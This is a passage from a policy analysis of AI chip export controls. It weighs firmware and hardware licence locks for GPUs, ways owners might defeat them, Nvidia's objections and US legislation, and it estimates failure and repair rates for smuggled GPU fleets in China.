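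In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and could have the lock on chips within a year. As of December 2026, no chipmaker has announced an AI chip with this lock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock extra functions on Intel's chips, as an example of a licensing system in commercial use. This is some evidence that signed licences are practical, but Intel's chips still work without the extra functions.

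### How long a licence should last

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At an assumed 1.7 GHz, a chip would use them in 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days of continuous running. An owner could make the licence last longer by running the chip more slowly, but the chip would do no more work in total.

With shorter licences, a listed unit stops sooner, but the chip needs more renewals and has to record each one. The safest record is a row of write-once fuses like those used for rollback protection. If the chip burns one fuse per licence, the number of spare fuses limits how many licences it can use. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and must last five years, each licence has to cover about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. If it has 30, each licence has to cover two months.

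| Licence length | Clock cycles at 1.7 GHz | Licences per chip over five years | Average time until a listed unit stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1,826 | 12 hours |
| 6.8 days | 10¹⁵ | 268 | 3.4 days |
| 18 days | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 100 | 9 days |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 61 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 20 | 45 days |

The last column assumes that the chip runs continuously, that its owner has no licences saved up, and that the regulator's decision is equally likely to come at any point in a licence.

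The shortest licences add little to export enforcement. Someone who pays $1 million for a smuggled server expects to use it for years, so a lock that stops it after six weeks would ruin the purchase almost as much as one that stops it overnight. Daily licences make more sense for another of Petrie's purposes, which is to let regulators halt AI training quickly if a model turns out to be dangerous.

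Restarts use up licences faster, because the firmware design discards whatever remains of the current licence when the chip loses power. Suppose a chip has room to record 100 licences of 18 days each, and its owner switches the server off and on every 30 days. The chip uses one full licence and 12 days of a second, then loses the rest. At two licences every 30 days, it would run out of room after 1,500 days, or about four years, and couldn't accept another licence even if its owner had done nothing wrong. A manufacturer would therefore have to choose longer licences than the simple division suggests.

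Petrie suggests an alternative for chips without suitable memory. Each time such a chip starts, it produces a request containing random data and accepts only a licence that answers that request. An old licence won't match the new request, so the chip doesn't need to keep a record of used licences. But someone has to fetch a new licence after every restart. After a power cut, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would need 10,000 new licences before it was fully running again.

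Signing the licences is easy. If the world had 20 million licensed chips, each needing a new licence every 6.8 days, the regulator would sign about 34 licences per second, which an ordinary server could manage. Deciding who should get them takes more work, so the regulator would probably approve whole data centres for months at a time and let a computer issue the individual licences.

Mistakes also do more harm than they do under a cut-off. Wrongly refusing licences to a compliant owner stops GPUs that work, whereas wrongly refusing a spare part only keeps one broken GPU out of use. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of the chips in a 10,000-GPU data centre, 100 GPUs would stop, possibly during a training run that depends on all 10,000. The regulator could reduce this harm by continuing to issue short licences while an owner appeals.

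### Later designs

Research since 2024 has looked at what the meter should count and how to make the lock harder to remove. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives to counting clock cycles, including energy use, arithmetic operations and the data a GPU exchanges with its memory or with other GPUs. Counting traffic between GPUs would mainly affect large training runs, which split their work across many chips. It would be less useful against smuggling, where the aim is to stop the chip altogether. The paper also discusses chips that slow down instead of halting when a licence runs out. This would do less harm to an owner who renews late, but a smuggler could still use the chip.

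In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose counting arithmetic operations and using the licences as a "pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt AI development. They expect manufacturers to include the lock only if a regulation or treaty requires it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the most detailed new design. The design replaces the single lock in firmware with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block performs a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or passing data in the right direction, and has its own allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its part and the chip's results become useless. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly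 0.5% of a chip with as many transistors as an H100.

Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on. It then produces a random number and waits for a signed licence that matches it. This should hinder smugglers, who have to unplug a server to ship it. The server would arrive in China with no allowance and need fresh licences before it did any work. Under the 2024 firmware design, by contrast, a smuggler could save unused licences and send them with the machine.

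A design flaw in the security blocks could stop an honest owner's chip even when its licence is valid. Each renewal would also send about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data out of the building. Operators who keep their machines off the internet may worry that someone could hide confidential information in that data.

### Getting the lock onto chips

A smuggled H100 already running in Shanghai has no licence lock and will get one only if its owner installs new firmware. The owner has good reason not to, since the old firmware will keep working.

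If Nvidia refuses to update a chip, the owner can't install the lock through an update. To get smugglers to install it, Nvidia would have to combine the lock with bug fixes and support for new CUDA versions, and make the package easy to get. Owners would then have to choose between old software and a chip that needs a licence. But today's drivers may run new versions of PyTorch until about 2030, so most owners could put off the choice until an H100 was eight years old. Nvidia would also have to tell owners what the update did, or risk breaking computer-misuse laws.

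Petrie suggests that a government could order owners to install the firmware. If that isn't possible, BIS could make installation a condition of keeping a "presumption of approval" for future chip purchases, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Owners would use attestation to show they had complied.

These inducements would probably work on a cloud company in Malaysia that has warranties to lose and wants to buy more GPUs next year. They offer nothing to the owner of a smuggled server, who usually has no valid warranty and buys through front companies. A voluntary update would still have some value, because a lawful owner might install it and years later sell the GPU, with the lock, to a smuggler. It would not affect chips that smugglers have already moved to China.

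Fitting the lock before sale is much better, because it doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation. The factory loads the new firmware and sets the chip to reject older versions. Every chip then needs licences wherever it ends up, including one that a front company orders and immediately ships to China. Nvidia could add a firmware lock to models it already makes. A lock built into the hardware would take two to four years to reach new chips, according to an estimate that Petrie quotes from the Center for a New American Security's report.

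Chips sold without the lock would matter less as total computing power grew. Petrie's 2025 paper cites an estimate that the combined computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had the lock, the older chips would provide half of the total after ten months and about 19% after two years. Their share in China would fall more slowly, because smugglers would seek them out and pay more for them.

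The lock can't detect smuggling by itself. A front company in Malaysia could request licences as if the servers were still there and email the files to Shanghai. But it would have to keep doing this for as long as the servers ran, and at each renewal the regulator could demand a timed attestation or an inspection. At present, such a company can disappear once it has shipped the servers.

### Ways to defeat the lock

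The owner has the chip and can try to tamper with it, for example by interfering with the meter or the mechanism that halts it. Petrie acknowledges that the firmware design can't fully prevent this on current hardware. The argument for using the design anyway is that tampering may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

How much the cost of a workaround deters buyers depends on the price of the chips. If an eight-GPU B300 server costs $1 million, a workaround costing $10,000 per GPU would add only 8% to the buyer's costs. To deter buyers, the lock would have to make tampering far more expensive, or likely to destroy the chip.

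It also matters who is attacking. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who are afraid of being caught from those who will spend heavily and don't care who finds out. A cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia is afraid of being caught. A Chinese data centre full of smuggled GPUs may be closer to the second type, because American inspectors can't enter it and it has no approval to lose. The security blocks are mainly meant to withstand a secret $1 billion project by a non-state group. Petrie treats a government that openly tries to unlock the chips as a more ambitious test.

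Exploiting software faults is a cheaper way to defeat the lock. In 2021 Nvidia put a limit on cryptocurrency mining into some of its gaming cards, and users overcame it. Petrie expects a licence lock to be simpler than that limit, because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of program from another. But if Nvidia signed one release with a serious flaw, owners could keep using that release on any chip whose rollback minimum allowed it. Petrie therefore recommends that independent researchers test the firmware before release and that the manufacturer pay people who report faults.

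An attacker who stole the regulator's signing key could produce unlimited licences without touching the chips. Petrie would require several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two out of three, and use different keys for different batches of chips. A stolen key would be hard to replace. In the firmware design, owners would have to install an update containing the new public key, which smugglers wouldn't do. In the security blocks, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can change it.

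Stockpiling requires no technical skill. An owner who requests licences early and saves them can keep a chip running after the regulator stops issuing more. Ten spare licences of 10¹⁵ cycles each would last 68 days. The regulator can limit stockpiling by issuing new licences only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. It can't prevent stockpiling entirely without burdening honest owners, who need a few licences in reserve in case the licensing service fails.

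### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In its August 2025 post, Nvidia objects to any built-in control that lets someone else disable a GPU, mainly because it would create a single point of failure. Nvidia argues that good security uses several safeguards so that no single fault can bring down a whole system, whereas a kill switch is a single mechanism designed to bring it down. The company notes that its GPUs are in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

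Part of this argument doesn't apply to offline licensing, because the design has no stop command for an attacker to send. But an attacker could try to prevent the regulator from issuing licences. If that succeeded for long enough, every locked chip would stop as its licence ran out, within about a week if licences lasted 6.8 days. Petrie (2025) points out that destroying every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently.

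In response, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the key in different places and making licences last long enough for staff to restore a failed service. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because each backup is another copy for someone to steal, and requiring more signatures makes it easier to hold up renewals. Longer licences are safer for hospitals and banks that rely on the chips, and they weaken export enforcement only slightly, so they seem a sensible concession to Nvidia's argument. Applying the lock only to data-centre AI chips would also spare the GPUs inside scanners and cars, though not services that a hospital runs on rented GPUs.

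Nvidia cites the historical example of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed to encrypt phone calls and data while still letting the government decrypt them. The Clinton administration introduced it in 1993. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw the following year, and that only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center also warns that attackers could use offline licensing as a backdoor to disable American chips, and that any flaws in the mechanism would remain in old chips after being fixed in newer ones.

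The 1994 flaw let people use Clipper's encryption while preventing the government from reading their messages. It did not allow unauthorised access through the backdoor, as the Center says. This is more like a smuggler getting around a licence lock than a hacker seizing control of one, so the episode is better evidence that such controls fail than that they endanger their users. Clipper also gave the government access to private conversations, while a licence lock doesn't need to read anything the chip is working on. The comparison is strongest on trust, because buyers had little reason to choose a product with a government control in it, and Nvidia's foreign customers might feel the same.

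Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that AI chips need periodic authorisation, and compare this to remotely deactivating a stolen iPhone. Nvidia rejects the analogy in its post because the phone's user controls that feature and can choose not to use it. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Nvidia is right that the phone is a poor analogy, since the licence lock works against whoever has the chip. But in the post, Nvidia mainly attacks controls that operate without the user's "knowledge and consent". If Nvidia disclosed the lock before the sale and the buyer accepted it in the contract, it wouldn't be a hidden backdoor, even if the buyer disliked it.

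Hendrycks and colleagues want such features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and would keep ordinary export controls alongside them. They don't claim the features would be perfectly secure. Aiming for less than perfect security is reasonable if the risk to lawful owners stays small, because a lock that half of smugglers could defeat would still lower the value of a smuggled chip.

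### Foster's proposal and the Chip Security Act

According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Illinois congressman Bill Foster was planning a bill on chip licensing in May 2025, three months before Nvidia's post. It would direct regulators to write rules for tracking AI chips and for preventing them from starting if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said Nvidia's products already contained much of the tracking technology. Preventing unlicensed chips from starting would be technically harder, but he thought it was time to discuss with manufacturers how they would do it.

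Checking the licence only at start-up would be weaker than Petrie's design, because an owner could start a server with a valid licence and then leave it on. Petrie's meter keeps counting while the chip runs, so the owner would need another licence even if the server never restarted.

Congress has moved away from locking chips and towards tracking them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced, would have required location verification within 180 days. The Commerce Department would only have had to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. But it could later have required any additional mechanism it found appropriate, which critics such as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw as an opening for kill switches.

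By March 2026 the bill's supporters were presenting the absence of a lock as an advantage. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that backed the bill, told members of Congress that the required mechanisms would not affect how the chips function. In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop outside an approved area. The amendment also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

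The chances of some chip legislation passing have improved since then. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. Committee members want these bills in the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico). But if the Chip Security Act passed with Huizenga's June wording, it would help BIS find diverted GPUs without giving it a new way to stop them. A requirement for operating licences would have to come from the separate, stricter bill that Foster is planning.

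The technical evidence also supports tracking chips more than locking them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, responds to the industry's doubts about the Chip Security Act by pointing out that prototype location checks already run on H100s. It also objects to the demand that the technology be validated at global scale before the law requires it, since global validation would require deploying it. This is a fair argument for location checks, which can fail without stopping the chip. A failed lock could shut down a data centre, so it would be reasonable to test locks first on a few thousand GPUs whose owners had agreed.

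BIS might not need a new law for such a trial. Huizenga's text does not change the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers, and BIS can already attach conditions to individual export licences. It could, for example, require a firmware lock on some of the H200s it approves for China. Petrie expected that manufacturers might accept a lock if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, and these sales would test that prediction. Nvidia still says publicly that its chips should have no kill switches, and the compliance programme it announced on 30 November 2026 relies on monitoring and inspections.

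## Refusing parts and repairs, and estimating how fast the hardware is lost

A licence lock would miss the GPUs that are already in China. Refusing parts and repairs affects all of them, but only as each one breaks. The damage depends on how often GPUs break and how many of the broken ones their owners can fix without Nvidia. Based on the failure data, a fleet without Nvidia's parts probably loses between 1% and 9% of its GPUs a year, depending largely on how good the local repairers are. An Nvidia spokesperson implied a faster loss in the July 2025 Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg carried, calling the use of restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

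### Which parts fail

The most detailed public count comes from Meta. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s. It traces 324 of them to a particular kind of hardware:

| Failed part | Interruptions | Where a listed owner can get another |
|---|---|---|
| GPU (general fault) | 148 | Second-hand, smuggled or rebuilt modules |
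| HBM | 72 | Only with a whole module or GPU package |
| Other faults in the GPU module | 48 | Mostly the same, though thermal paste is easy to buy |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | Several makers |
| Network cards | 7 | Several makers |
| Drives and power supplies | 6 | Many makers |
| Central processors and main memory | 4 | Many makers |
| Chassis and expansion boards | 4 | Second-hand servers |

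GPU modules account for 268 of the 324, or 83%. This makes a cut-off more effective, because only Nvidia supplies these modules. Fans don't appear in the list, and power supplies appear three times. Both wear out, but servers usually have more of them than they need, so one failure rarely stops a job.

The board that connects the eight modules has no row of its own. Faults in the links between GPUs can come from the board, a module, a connector or careless installation. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, describes a newer cluster of 504 B200s in South Korea. Lablup recorded ten GPU faults there in 55 days, and five were link errors, the most common type.

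### From a fault to a replacement

Some faults can be fixed without a new part. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI servers. An H100 server has more than 100 parts that a technician can replace on site. When monitoring software detects a problem, Google takes the server offline, runs stress tests for many hours and uses an AI model to identify the part most likely to be causing it. The technician then follows a set plan for that type of part. For a central processor, the technician first reseats it (takes it out and plugs it back in), then swaps it, then swaps the motherboard, with new tests after each step. Reseating a part once fixes many failures.

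An owner without Nvidia's support can do all of this except replace the parts that only Nvidia makes. Diagnosis doesn't depend on Nvidia. Google's system handled 93.9% of H100 cases automatically, and it needed only a tenth as much data to learn the H200 because it had already learned the H100. Similarly, a Chinese cloud company with thousands of lawfully bought A800s and H800s could presumably apply its experience with them to smuggled H100s.

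When a GPU module needs replacing, an ordinary owner fits a spare and makes a warranty claim for the broken one. RDP, a hardware vendor, tells buyers to keep error logs and failure records tagged with serial numbers, because these turn a complaint that a GPU "seems flaky" into an approved return. Nvidia has front-line teams that then check whether the customer is entitled to a replacement, according to *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry*, an anonymous set of industry notes. Sources told Reuters that Nvidia usually replaces a GPU if it is outside China and still under warranty, which normally lasts three years.

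A warranty claim on a listed unit should fail at the entitlement check. The owner then has to find a module elsewhere, pay for a repair or run the server with seven GPUs. Most owners of diverted units had no warranty claim to lose, but some may have been claiming through the front company that bought the server. A single module is small enough to mail, so a smuggler could send a dead one from Shanghai to Malaysia, have the front company return it as if it had never left, and bring the replacement back to China. Listing the module's serial number would stop this, but refusing customers with Chinese addresses wouldn't, because the claim comes from Malaysia.

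This benefit is temporary, because H100s that shipped in 2023 are now outside a three-year warranty wherever they are. Even lawful owners in China can't stockpile many parts, since US rules generally bar exporting parts to be kept there as spares.

### Repair shops in Shenzhen

Reuters found about a dozen small companies in China that repair advanced Nvidia chips. The two it spoke to, both in Shenzhen, mostly fix H100s. The owners of one had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before moving into AI chips in late 2024. Their company repairs up to 500 AI chips a month for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each ($1,400 to $2,800), and has a test room with space for 256 servers where it can simulate a customer's data centre. The other company, which used to rent out GPUs, can repair up to 200 AI chips a month and charges about 10% of the original selling price.

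These are the companies' own figures for their best months, and neither gave a success rate. But repair is an easy choice at these prices. An owner who sent in 900 GPUs a year at 20,000 yuan each would pay about $2.5 million, roughly the grey-market price of two or three B300 servers.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*, these shops can replace fans, and can probably also fix capacitors and other power components, damaged connector pins, and cracked solder joints under the GPU. They can't repair a cracked processor, or a package whose interposer (the layer that joins the processor to its HBM) has come apart. The article calls these fatal faults relatively rare. The list is partly inferred from Reuters' reporting, so it's better evidence of which repairs are possible than of what the shops do every day.

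The hardware reviewers Gamers Nexus travelled through Hong Kong, Shenzhen and several other cities for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), and met repairers who salvage chips from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. One repairer thought it wasn't difficult to unsolder a GPU and "reball" it, which means replacing the grid of tiny solder balls that connects the chip to its board. Anyone who can do this reliably can move a working GPU to another board.

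Some shops also rebuild cards with more memory than Nvidia's versions have. That skill is less useful for an H100, because its high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the processor. If a memory stack fails, the shop usually has to find another package.

Such packages can be smuggled into China as well as salvaged from broken machines there, and a bare GPU is much easier to hide than a server. Gamers Nexus spoke to a Chinese national in the United States who buys video cards, strips them and ships the bare GPUs to Chinese companies, in breach of US export law.

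### Using dead modules for parts

Failed modules are a source of parts because they don't all fail in the same way. Suppose that out of 100 dead modules, 60 have a faulty circuit board and a good GPU package, and 40 have a good board and a faulty package. A shop that can move packages between boards could make up to 40 working modules without new parts. These numbers are invented, and a real shop would ruin some packages while moving them, but it might also save many of the 60 more simply, by replacing a capacitor. An owner with no supplier can therefore still recover a good share of the losses.

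Owners can also strip whole servers for parts, as airlines under a parts embargo do with grounded jets. If an owner had 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers and 9% of the GPUs failed at random in a year, 9,100 would still work. The chance that all eight GPUs in a given server survive is 0.91⁸, or 47%, so only about 588 servers would still be complete. By regrouping the working GPUs, the owner could fill 1,137 servers and strip the other 113.

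Each stripped server yields a connecting board, a set of fans, power supplies and network cards. These parts become more plentiful as the modules run out, so they are unlikely to limit the size of the fleet. But regrouping the modules takes labour and can mix modules with different firmware versions.

### How often GPUs fail

In the Llama 3 count, GPU and HBM faults caused 220 interruptions on 16,384 GPUs in 54 days. Extended to a year, that gives a first estimate of (220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54), or 9.1%.

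The table in Meta's paper gives the 148 GPU faults as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The count is probably correct, because the categories add up to 419 only with 148 GPU faults. If the percentage were correct instead, there would have been 126 GPU faults and the yearly rate would be 8.2%, which changes little.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent, recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3. HBM and GPU processor faults made up 30% of the newer job's interruptions. With eight GPUs per server, that is a fault rate of 3.2% per GPU per year. The true rate could be nearer 5%, because another 18% of interruptions were classed as "PCIe device", a category that combines GPU errors with a firmware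 bug in the drives.

Meta attributes the drop in GPU processor faults to fixing specific failure modes and quickly removing GPUs that malfunction. A listed owner could only partly copy this, because it can't easily replace the GPUs it removes.

Lablup's ten faults on 504 B200s in 55 days equal an annual fault rate of 13%. With so few events, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 6% and 24%. The data are still useful because the B200 is much newer than the H100, and smugglers' customers have been moving to it.

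A fourth set of figures comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 146 days, 608 H100s had 24 memory errors that the hardware couldn't correct, or about 10 errors per 100 H100s a year. Each H100 had such errors 3.2 times as often as an A100, which the researchers attribute to the H100's larger memory.

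Two other reports suggest much higher rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are per eight-GPU server, they come to between 3% and 7.5% per GPU a year, even if every failure was in a GPU. If they are per GPU, the annual rate is far higher.

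Reuters' sources in China said that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If those lifetimes are averages and the risk of failure is constant, between 18% and 39% of GPUs need a repair each year. The sources were describing H100s and A100s that had run around the clock for years, and "repair" could include replacing a fan. People in the repair trade also don't see the GPUs that keep running. Still, nobody has published better data on the machines that a cut-off would target.

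### Why an interruption is not a lost GPU

Most of these figures count events that stopped a program, and a GPU can stop a program without breaking. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that need a reset, a repair or a replacement. It cites one study in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and another, of 256 GPUs, in which restarting could resolve 73%. Both figures cover all failures, not just those of GPUs.

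A GPU can also repair some of its own memory. When an H100 finds an error in HBM that it can't correct, it marks the faulty row and, at the next reset, substitutes a spare one. Cui and colleagues found that this and related mechanisms dealt with 92% of such errors on Delta's H100s. The process needs nothing from Nvidia after the GPU leaves the factory, so refusing support doesn't affect it. It can be slow, though. In one case, the server took 19 hours to return to service.

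A GPU that runs out of spare rows has a more serious fault, and Delta's staff replace GPUs that repeatedly report this. The H100s failed to handle 8% of errors, or about two in 146 days, which is equivalent to 0.8% of the GPUs a year. A reset may have fixed some of those.

An earlier version of the paper, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues' *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), comes closest to counting GPUs that were beyond repair. Over 855 days, 4 of 848 older GPUs failed to substitute a spare memory row for a faulty one, mostly during initial testing, and staff probably replaced them. That is 0.2% a year, which is a lower limit because it covers only memory failures.

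The same version shows how misleading error counts can be. Delta logged almost 39,000 memory errors of one type, and a single GPU produced 99% of them. In a milder case at Meta, 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations all came from seven servers. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, sometimes because it had slowed down rather than stopped. The standard first response to all ten GPU faults there was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server.

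| Source | What it counts | Yearly rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup | GPU faults on 504 B200s | 13% |
| Cui and colleagues | Uncorrectable memory errors on 608 H100s | 10% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions from GPU and HBM faults | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from GPU processor and HBM faults | 3% |
| Cui and colleagues | Older GPUs that ran out of spare memory rows | 0.2% |

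Nvidia's accounts offer a rough check on how many GPUs it has to replace. According to Warranty Week's *U.S. Semiconductor Warranty Expenses* (2026), the company paid $894 million in warranty claims in 2025, up from $81 million the year before, and set aside another $2.59 billion for future claims. American chipmakers as a group set aside 1.09% of their sales, largely because of Nvidia. If a replacement costs the maker a quarter of the selling price, that is enough to replace 4.4% of products during a three-year warranty, or about 1.5% a year.

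That calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the quarter is an assumption, some of the money pays for repairs, and server makers bear part of the cost. Even so, the result would be hard to reconcile with Nvidia replacing 9% of its GPUs every year.

### Calculating the decline of a fleet

Suppose an owner starts with N₀ GPUs. Each year a fraction f of them fail, and the owner restores a fraction r of the failures to working order. The fraction lost for good is f(1 − r), so the fraction that survives the year is 1 − f(1 − r). After t years, the number left is:

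N(t) = N₀(1 − f(1 − r))ᵗ

If 10,000 GPUs fail at a rate of f = 9% a year and none are repaired, 10,000 × 0.91³ = 7,536 remain after three years. If the owner can repair 70% of the failed GPUs, the yearly loss falls to 2.7%, and 10,000 × 0.973³ = 9,212 remain. At this failure rate, how much Nvidia can achieve by refusing parts therefore depends on whether local repairs work, which makes a difference of about 1,700 GPUs.

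The case with no repairs is too pessimistic if f comes from a count of interruptions, because it treats every interruption as a dead GPU. It's better to split r into two parts. If s is the share of failures that clear with a restart, and q is the share of the rest that a shop can fix, then r = s + (1 − s)q. With no repair shops, 8,055 GPUs remain after three years if s is ByteDance's 22.7%, and 9,289 remain if s is the smaller study's 73%. If shops can also fix half of the failures that a restart doesn't clear, the results rise to 8,992 and 9,640.

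Nobody has published a value for q, so the 70% above is only an illustration. The next table shows how much the answer changes with both quantities. It includes the 18% and 39% that follow from the lifetimes Reuters' sources gave.

| Yearly failure rate (f) | Left after 3 years, r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | Years until half are lost, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9,127 | 9,470 | 9,732 | 22.8 |
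| 9% | 7,536 | 8,466 | 9,212 | 7.3 |
| 13% | 6,585 | 7,838 | 8,875 | 5.0 |
| 18% | 5,514 | 7,097 | 8,466 | 3.5 |
| 39% | 2,270 | 4,495 | 6,885 | 1.4 |

Only the bottom row looks like the failure that Nvidia predicts, and only if repairs rarely succeed. That combination is unlikely, because a failure rate as high as 39% would have to include many minor faults, which are the easiest for shops to fix.

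The failure rate f probably changes as GPUs age, but the formula assumes that it stays the same. Delta's worst GPUs failed during initial testing, which suggests that failures are more common in the first few months, and Reuters' sources blamed years of constant use for a recent rise in failures. If f were 9% in the first year, 15% in the second and 25% in the third, then without repairs 5,801 GPUs would remain after three years instead of 7,536. The formula also assumes that a repaired GPU is as reliable as any other, which is optimistic for a chip that has been unsoldered and moved to a salvaged board.

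If f = 9%, an owner who needs 10,000 working GPUs at the end of three years has to buy 13,270 at the start with no repairs, or 10,856 with r = 0.7. On these figures, refusing parts adds between 9% and 33% to the cost of a smuggled fleet. That would hurt buyers, but it probably wouldn't deter many who already pay the grey-market premium.

### Repair capacity and newly smuggled chips

The two Shenzhen companies can repair up to 700 AI chips a month between them, or 8,400 a year. If 9% of chips fail each year, that would be enough to repair every failure in a fleet of about 93,000. Of the roughly 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate, around 42,000 would fail each year, about five times as many as the two companies can repair.

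However, there are about a dozen such companies. They could handle 42,000 failures if each repaired an average of 290 chips a month, which is between the capacities of the two that spoke to Reuters. Those two may well be larger than the rest, and the shops also repair lawfully imported A100s and gaming cards. On the other hand, some of the 42,000 failures would need only a restart, and the industry was less than a year old when Reuters described it. Repair capacity might limit owners for a while, but two small firms entered the business within months, so it can presumably expand if demand grows.

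New GPUs affect the size of a fleet more than repairs do. If a fraction f of the GPUs fail each year, a fraction r of those are repaired, and S new ones arrive, the number left at the end of the year is the number at the start multiplied by 1 − f(1 − r), plus S. An owner with 10,000 GPUs, a 9% failure rate and no repairs can keep the fleet at full size by buying 900 a year. If the owner buys only 500 a year, the fleet shrinks to 8,905 after three years without repairs, but grows to 10,672 if 70% of failures are repaired.

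The same arithmetic applies to China as a whole. The 466,000 chips arrived in a little over three years, an average of roughly 143,000 a year. Replacing every chip that failed would take 42,000 a year without repairs, or about 12,600 if owners could repair 70% of failures. Smuggling would therefore have to fall by about 70% before the stock began to shrink, even if nobody in China could fix a GPU, and by more than 90% at that repair rate. Refusing parts can shrink a fixed stock, but it achieves very little without border controls and customer checks, and becomes more valuable the better they work.

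### Failure compared with obsolescence

GPUs lose importance even if they never break, because newer ones keep arriving. Petrie cites a ten-month doubling time for Nvidia's combined computing power. At that rate, a fleet that began with 1% of the total would have 0.08% after three years, even if every GPU kept working. If 9% of the fleet failed each year and nobody repaired it, the share would be 0.06%. A 9% annual failure rate would take more than seven years to halve the fleet, while growth elsewhere would halve its share in ten months.

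This comparison suits a government that cares about who leads in AI. It is less useful for judging what the owner can do with the machines, since an H100 runs a given model as fast in its fifth year as in its first. This is why estimates of useful life differ. *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*, a post on a computing law blog, puts the useful life of GPUs at two to three years for cutting-edge training, but notes that many large operators spread the cost over five to six years in their accounts.

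Owners in China have more reason than most to keep old hardware, because they pay more for replacements and can't be sure of getting them. In 2025, Shenzhen shops still had customers willing to pay for repairs to the A100, which came out in 2020. At a 9% annual failure rate, an American cloud company that retired its GPUs after three years would lose at most a quarter of them to failures. An owner who kept them for six years would lose 43% without repairs, or 15% with r = 0.7, and probably more if older GPUs fail more often. A cut-off therefore does the most harm to owners who expect to run their GPUs longest, but they also have the most time to find a good repairer.

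## What earlier cut-offs achieved

Estimates of how fast China's smuggled GPUs will go out of service depend on assumed repair rates, because nobody has counted how many have failed. Suppliers have cut off support for other kinds of equipment long enough to see the effects, which have varied widely. Russian airlines lost Western parts and maintenance in March 2022, and four years later about four in five of their aircraft were still in service. Russian soldiers lost Starlink satellite internet in February 2026, and most of their terminals stopped working within days. People also debate what a cut-off would do to ASML's chipmaking machines in China and Europe's F-35 fighter jets, but there is little evidence because nobody has fully cut off either.

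### Western aircraft in Russia

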